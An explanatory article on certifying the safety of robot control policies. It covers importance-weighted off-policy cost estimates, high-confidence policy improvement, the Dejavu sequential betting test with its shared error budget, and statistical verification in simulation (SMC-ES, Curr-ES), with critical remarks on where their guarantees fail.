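Suppose the current policy takes a certain corner tight in 20% of runs and wide in the other 80%. A candidate trained in the simulator would take it each way half the time. The log holds 1,000 runs of the current policy.

| Manoeuvre | Recorded runs | Collisions | Weight | Weighted collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight turn | 200 | 20 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 | 50 |
| Wide turn | 800 | 0 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 0 |

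The weight is the candidate's probability of the manoeuvre divided by the old policy's. The candidate would make 2.5 times as many tight turns, so each recorded collision counts as 2.5. The weighted estimate is 50 collisions per 1,000 runs, which is correct because the candidate would turn tightly in 500 of the runs and collide in a tenth of those.

The same idea, called importance weighting or importance sampling, works for runs of many steps. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state multiplied, at every step, by the policy's probability of the action and the dynamics' probability of the next state. Dividing the candidate's probability by the old policy's gives

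$$\frac{P(\tau\mid\pi_{\text{new}})}{P(\tau\mid\pi_{\text{old}})}=\frac{d_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{d_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}=\prod_t\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

The starting-state probability $d_0$ and the dynamics $T$ cancel, so the engineer doesn't need to know the floor's friction or anything else about the physics. Later actions can't affect a cost that has already occurred, so the weight for a cost at step $t$ needs only the actions up to that step:

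$$w_t=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid s_i)},\qquad J_C(\pi_{\text{new}})=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma_c^t\,w_t\,c_t\Bigr].$$

The old policy must have some chance of taking every action the candidate might take. If the old policy never turns tightly, the log contains no tight turns to reweight, and the estimate leaves out their consequences. A controller that always chooses the same action in a given state therefore provides almost no useful data for this method. The log must also include the old policy's probability for each action.

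### Why long tasks are hard

The weights multiply over a run. If the candidate is 1.2 times as likely as the old policy to choose each recorded action, their product is about 6 after 10 steps and 9,100 after 50. If it is 0.8 times as likely each time, the product after 50 steps is about 0.000014.

The average weight is always 1, so the estimate is right on average, but a handful of runs can account for nearly all the total weight. Suppose that at each step the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, while the candidate prefers one of them by 60% to 40%. The variance of the weight is 0.04 after one step, about 6 after 50 steps and about $10^{17}$ after 1,000. A typical 1,000-step run ends with a weight of about a billionth, so an estimate of late costs from a log of a few thousand such runs would almost certainly be close to zero, however high those costs really were.

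*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem the curse of horizon. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the mean squared error can grow as fast as $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps, even when each cost has its own weight. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that weighting each cost separately can even produce a higher variance than giving every cost the weight of the whole run.

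### High-confidence policy improvement

Before acting on such an estimate, an engineer also needs a bound on its error. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) derived one for reward in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. They tested it on 100,000 runs of a 20-step version of mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. Every return was scaled to between 0 and 1. After weighting, the returns averaged 0.191, but the largest observed was 316 and the largest possible was over a billion.

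Standard confidence bounds loosen as the largest possible weighted return grows. In this example, one standard method gave a 95% lower bound of −5.8 million on the true average. Thomas and colleagues capped each weighted return at about 100 and obtained a lower bound of 0.154. Capping cannot raise an average, so a lower bound on the capped average reward is also a lower bound on the true one. For cost, the engineer needs an upper bound, and capping can make that bound too low.

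A follow-up, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), uses the bound in a procedure for finding and testing a new policy. The user chooses a minimum performance and an acceptable error probability $\delta$. The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded runs to find one candidate policy and the other four fifths to test it. If the lower bound on the candidate's performance reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

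The split prevents a common statistical mistake. If the algorithm tested two bad policies on the same data, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed could be 10%. A search through thousands of policies would almost certainly find one that passed by luck. Choosing a single candidate before looking at the test data keeps the chance of passing a bad policy at 5%.

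On mountain car, the version with an exact guarantee found an improvement with 900 runs, or with 400 when the algorithm limited how far the candidate could move from the original policy. A version based on the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, needed as few as 50 runs, but its guarantee is only approximate. With $\delta$ at 5%, fewer than 0.6% of the mountain-car trials accepted a policy worse than the minimum, and no trials did in the other two test problems.

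*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses importance weights to check whether policies satisfy safety constraints, with an upper bound from Student's t-test. The test assumes that the average of the weighted values is roughly normally distributed, which is risky for costs when rare runs have very large weights. A sample that misses those runs has too low an average and too small a spread, so the upper bound will also tend to be too low.

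These procedures give weaker guarantees when an engineer uses them repeatedly. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) bounded the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in $k$ tests at $2\delta$. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to $k\delta$ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With $\delta=0.05$, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 tests and no longer guarantees anything.

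### Dejavu's test

Tangri and Calliess designed their method, Dejavu, for an unlimited series of tests. It starts with a safe baseline policy that is already in use. A learning algorithm trains a candidate in the simulator, starting from the baseline and penalizing large departures from it, which keeps the weights closer to 1. The software then freezes the candidate and scores it on real runs of the baseline.

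For each run, the software computes the weighted cost with a cap $\rho_{\max}$ on the cumulative weight:

$$X(\tau)=\sum_{t<H}\gamma_c^t\,\min(w_t,\rho_{\max})\,c_t .$$

In the experiments the cap is about 2.72, so with costs of at most 1 per step, $\gamma_c=0.99$ and runs of 1,000 steps, $X$ can't exceed $B\approx272$. Without the cap, a single run could have almost any value, so no useful bound would be possible.

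The upper bound comes from an imaginary bet. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the claim that the candidate's average weighted cost is $\ell$. After run $n$, the capital changes by

$$K_n=K_{n-1}\Bigl(1+\lambda_n\,\frac{\ell-X(\tau_n)}{B}\Bigr),$$

where the stake $\lambda_n$ depends only on earlier runs. Runs with a low weighted cost increase the capital, and runs with a high one reduce it. If the true average is $\ell$ or more, the bets break even or lose money on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ to at most $\alpha$. When the capital does reach $1/\alpha$, the gambler has strong evidence that the average is below the limit. Repeating the calculation for other claimed averages gives an upper confidence bound, and the bound falls to the limit at the same moment.

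Because the inequality covers every sample size at once, the software can check the result after each new batch of runs and stop as soon as the candidate passes. With an ordinary confidence interval, repeated checks would give the candidate many chances to pass by luck. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of bound to compare two robot policies, but it runs both on the task, whereas Dejavu runs only the baseline.

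Before comparing the bound with the limit, Dejavu adds the largest cost that could occur after step $H$. For 1,000-step runs, this adds only about 0.004.

If the total is within the limit, Dejavu makes the candidate the new baseline and starts an empty log. If the test runs out of data, or the capital is growing too slowly to reach the target in time, Dejavu keeps the old baseline and its log and tests another candidate.

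The test needs many runs even when the evidence is favourable. With a cost limit of 5 and $\alpha=0.01875$, the capital has to reach about 53. Because the algorithm caps the stake, a run with no cost raises the capital by only 0.94%. Passing therefore takes at least 427 runs of 1,000 steps, or about 12 hours of driving for a cart that makes ten decisions a second. A candidate with an average cost of 2.5 would need at least 850 runs on average.

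### Sharing the error budget

An engineer who allowed each test the same error probability would face the same problem as with $k\delta$. Dejavu fixes a total budget $\alpha$ for the whole lifetime of the system and releases it in shares that shrink quickly enough to add up to no more than the total:

$$\frac{\alpha}{1\times2}+\frac{\alpha}{2\times3}+\frac{\alpha}{3\times4}+\dots=\alpha .$$

With a budget of 0.075, the first three shares are 0.0375, 0.0125 and 0.00625. Each share covers all the tests that use one baseline policy. Half of the first share, 0.01875, goes to the first test, and the rest is kept for further candidates in case the first one fails.

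When a test promotes a candidate, its error probability carries over to the first test of the next baseline. For example, if the first candidate passes, the next test gets 0.01875 plus two thirds of the second share, or about 0.027. The budget still holds because a test that promotes a safe policy has made no error. If the promoted policy is unsafe, the one failure that the budget covers has already happened.

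Dejavu adapts this recycling from the online fallback method. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019) found in simulations that recycling helped noticeably when the real effects were close together at the start of a series, but made little difference when they were spread out. So Dejavu should benefit most when several good candidates come in a row.

Each refusal leaves a smaller allowed error probability $\alpha$ for later tests, but the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. If the first nine candidates fail, the tenth is tested at an allowed error probability of about 0.0002. Its test must reach a capital of 4,800 instead of 53, which takes about twice as many runs.

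Tangri and Calliess prove that the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy is at most $\alpha$ plus the probability that the initial policy was unsafe. In their experiments, these two terms are 0.075 and 0.025, so the bound is 10%. "Unsafe" again refers to the expected cost.

### What a bad simulator changes

The test uses real costs and the action probabilities of two known policies. A simulator with the wrong friction can produce a bad candidate, but it can't make that candidate's weighted cost on real runs look lower, so the test's error probability is the same for any simulator.

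The simulator affects how much data the test needs, because the test needs more runs when the candidate's real cost is closer to the limit. Suppose the limit is 5 and a candidate costs 3 in the simulator. If it also costs 3 in reality, the test needs at least about 1,060 runs on average. If the simulator underestimates the cost and the real cost is 4.5, the minimum rises to about 4,200. A test in the robot experiments could add at most 1,024 runs, so it would probably reject this candidate even though it is safe. A simulator that overestimates the cost does not cause this problem, but its candidates may be too cautious to earn much reward.

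The guarantee also requires that the candidate not depend on runs of the current baseline or on the results of earlier tests that used those runs. An engineer breaks this rule by using the runs to estimate the floor's friction and correct the simulator, then testing the next candidate on the same runs. Making the next candidate more cautious because the last one failed also breaks the rule. Data from earlier baselines is allowed, so the engineer can still improve the simulator after each promotion.

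### Three simulated comparisons

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three benchmarks, with 20 training runs on each. In one, a two-legged running robot incurs a cost when it exceeds 3.21 metres per second. In another, a small robot crosses an area with 16 hazards to reach a goal. The third is a frozen lake, a grid of 16 squares in which the agent often slips and should avoid icy squares. In all three, a second simulator stands in for the real system. It differs from the training simulator in that, for instance, the robot's motors are 10–30% stronger or the agent slips more often.

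All four methods started from the same safe policy. CPO learned directly in the target. SPiDR, which penalises disagreement between simulators, retrained its policy in simulation and deployed each version without testing it. High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI) used a fifth of its target data to train candidate policies with CPO and the rest to test them.

| Method | Reward | Violations | Target steps used, in millions (running / navigation / lake) |
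|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | highest | often deployed policies over the limit | 10 / 10 / 1 |
| Dejavu | highest of the safe methods | stayed within its guarantee | 9.57 / 8.65 / 0.80 |
| SPiDR | lower than Dejavu | stayed safe | 0, excluding tuning |
| HCPI | barely improved | stayed safe | 9.86 / 9.86 / 0.98 |

SPiDR's figure of zero excludes the target runs used to tune it. Tangri and Calliess chose its penalty weight by trying four or five values on each benchmark, with three training runs per value, and measuring the resulting policies in the target. On a physical machine, those trials would involve running policies that might be unsafe. Dejavu needed no tuning in the target, but it used almost as much data there as CPO. Ten million steps would take the cart about 12 days of continuous driving.

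The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of Dejavu's test. HCPI trained its candidates on a small amount of target data, while Dejavu trained each of its candidates on over four million simulated steps, so weaker candidates may partly explain HCPI's slow progress. On the two robot tasks, SPiDR had 30 rounds of retraining, while Dejavu could test up to 50 candidates. On the lake task, SPiDR had 10 rounds and Dejavu could test up to 40 candidates. More rounds might have raised SPiDR's reward.

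Twenty training runs are also too few to confirm a failure rate of at most 10%. Even if none of the 20 had ever deployed an unsafe policy, the true rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

### When the cap removes weight

The theorem assumes that the cumulative weight never exceeds the cap. If that were true, the average weight with the cap would be exactly 1, as it is without one. It was 0.80 on the running task, 0.92 on the navigation task and 0.98 on the lake, so the assumption was false in all three benchmarks and the 10% guarantee doesn't strictly apply to any of them.

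The error is in the dangerous direction. The cap reduces the weight of runs whose actions the candidate would choose much more often than the baseline does. If those runs are no more costly than the others, an average weight of 0.80 makes the estimated cost 20% too low, and a candidate with a real cost of 6 appears to cost 4.8, just under the limit of 5. If the candidate's favourite actions are also the dangerous ones, the error is larger. Tangri and Calliess bound it by

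$$c_{\max}\sum_{t<H}\gamma_c^t\,(1-\varrho_t),$$

where $\varrho_t$ is the average capped weight at step $t$. If $\varrho_t$ were 0.80 throughout, the bound would be 20, four times the limit on the running task. With 0.92 it would be 8, equal to the limit on the navigation task. The true errors were probably much smaller, since the bound assumes the maximum cost wherever weight is missing and the early steps, which count most, lose the least weight. Dejavu's policies also stayed safe in the experiments. That may be because the test demands such a large margin that moderate errors don't matter, but the theorem doesn't say so.

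Raising the cap would reduce the error but require more data. Raising it from 2.72 to 20 would increase the minimum number of runs from 427 to about 3,200. Keeping the candidate closer to the baseline would also reduce the error, but in a long task the difference has to be tiny. If the weight for a single step typically differs from 1 by only 4.5%, a cap of 2.72 would still remove nearly 30% of the average weight after 1,000 steps.

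Capping each step's weight before multiplying, as some other algorithms do, would be worse. With $\gamma_c=0.99$, the total stays bounded over long runs only if the per-step cap is below about 1.01, and ordinary differences between the policies would constantly exceed that. Tangri and Calliess prove that with a cap of 1 the estimate can't rise above the baseline's cost, so it would miss any extra cost the candidate adds.

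Dejavu also assumes that runs are independent, that they start from a fixed distribution of states, and that the real dynamics don't change. If the warehouse floor becomes slippery after the baseline data is logged, the test would approve candidates based on data from the old floor. Tangri and Calliess leave systems that change, or that run continuously without resets, to future work.

### Verifying an operating region in simulation

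Dejavu requires a robot that already has a safe policy in service. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) instead tests a policy in simulation, using starting states and disturbances drawn at random from a specified range. A run fails if it breaks a constraint at any step or earns too little reward. If enough runs are completed without a failure, the policy receives a certificate that gives an upper bound on its probability of failure under the conditions tested.

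Showing with 99% confidence that a policy fails at most 1% of the time takes 459 runs without a failure, because a policy that failed more often would pass all of them with a probability below 1%. This is a stricter kind of safety than Dejavu's because it concerns violations in individual runs, not an average cost. But the failure probability applies only to the simulator and the specified range of conditions.

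*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) uses the failures to improve the policy. Its method, Curr-ES, begins with a small region of starting states that is provably safe for a simplified linear model of the robot. It trains a neural network with an evolution strategy, which tries random changes to the network's weights and moves towards those that score well. If verification finds a failure, the method adds the failed scenario to the training set. If verification finds none, the method enlarges the region in one direction and repeats the process, until it can't verify any further enlargement.

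The final region was 6.14 times as large as the initial one for a pole balanced on a cart and 224.04 times as large for a quadrotor. If these are ratios of volume, as the paper's objective suggests, both regions grew by an average of about 57% along each axis, since the cart-pole's state has 4 numbers and the quadrotor's has 12.

The table shows the estimated probability that a simulated run violates a constraint. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a widely used learning algorithm, trained here with domain randomisation.

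| Method | Cart-pole, initial region | Cart-pole, enlarged | Quadrotor, initial region | Quadrotor, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curr-ES | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SAC | 13.66% | 20.20% | 8.58% | 18.69% |
| SAC with a reward for stability | 2.57% | 7.20% | 5.26% | 14.95% |
| SAC with a Lagrangian multiplier | 2.55% | 7.06% | 47.62% | 54.05% |
| SAC correcting a linear controller | 4.97% | 8.35% | 14.60% | 40.65% |

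The enlarged regions favour Curr-ES because they were selected to suit its policies, but the other methods also failed in the initial regions. Curr-ES needed far more computing power. It took about 2.5 hours to train for the cart-pole and 14 hours for the quadrotor on up to 1,000 processor cores, while the SAC methods took 4 and 10 hours on a single core.

Curcio and colleagues then tested Curr-ES against the linear controller on real machines, using versions trained with and without noise in the sensor readings and motor commands. On the cart-pole, the noise-trained version settled within 58 to 85 control steps under normal conditions, which is less than two seconds. The version trained without noise and the linear controller took about 700 to 1,000 steps. On the quadrotor, the noise-trained policy followed its route most accurately, with or without a powerful fan blowing at it. The linear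 controller failed with the fan on. These trials measured performance in a few situations, and they don't establish that violations are as rare on the real machines as they were certified to be in simulation.

A policy can pass verification in one simulator and still fail outside it. Curcio and colleagues also tested the policies from the first training stage, which had passed verification for the initial region. The version trained without noise failed to stabilise the cart-pole. For the quadrotor, neither version completed its route in a more realistic simulator, and the one trained with noise crashed. The final policies did transfer, and Curcio and colleagues treat the size of the verified region as a measure of readiness for deployment. That is plausible, but the final policies also had more training, which could also explain why they transferred, and the evidence comes from two machines.

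A certificate also applies only to the exact network that passed. Engineers often compress a network after training to fit it on a small computer, and compression can change the network's actions. Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* by training and verifying very small networks from the start. The researchers report that their policies need only 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes of memory and transferred successfully to a real cart-pole and quadrotor without retraining.

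An engineer could use simulated verification to choose the cart's first policy and Dejavu to approve later ones. Between these steps, the first policy still has to be shown to be safe on the real floor. In the robot benchmarks, Tangri and Calliess certified the initial policy from 256 of its own runs in the target. For the cart, those runs would need a shield, a low speed limit or a person ready to press the stop button, because the only evidence that the policy is safe would still come from a simulator.
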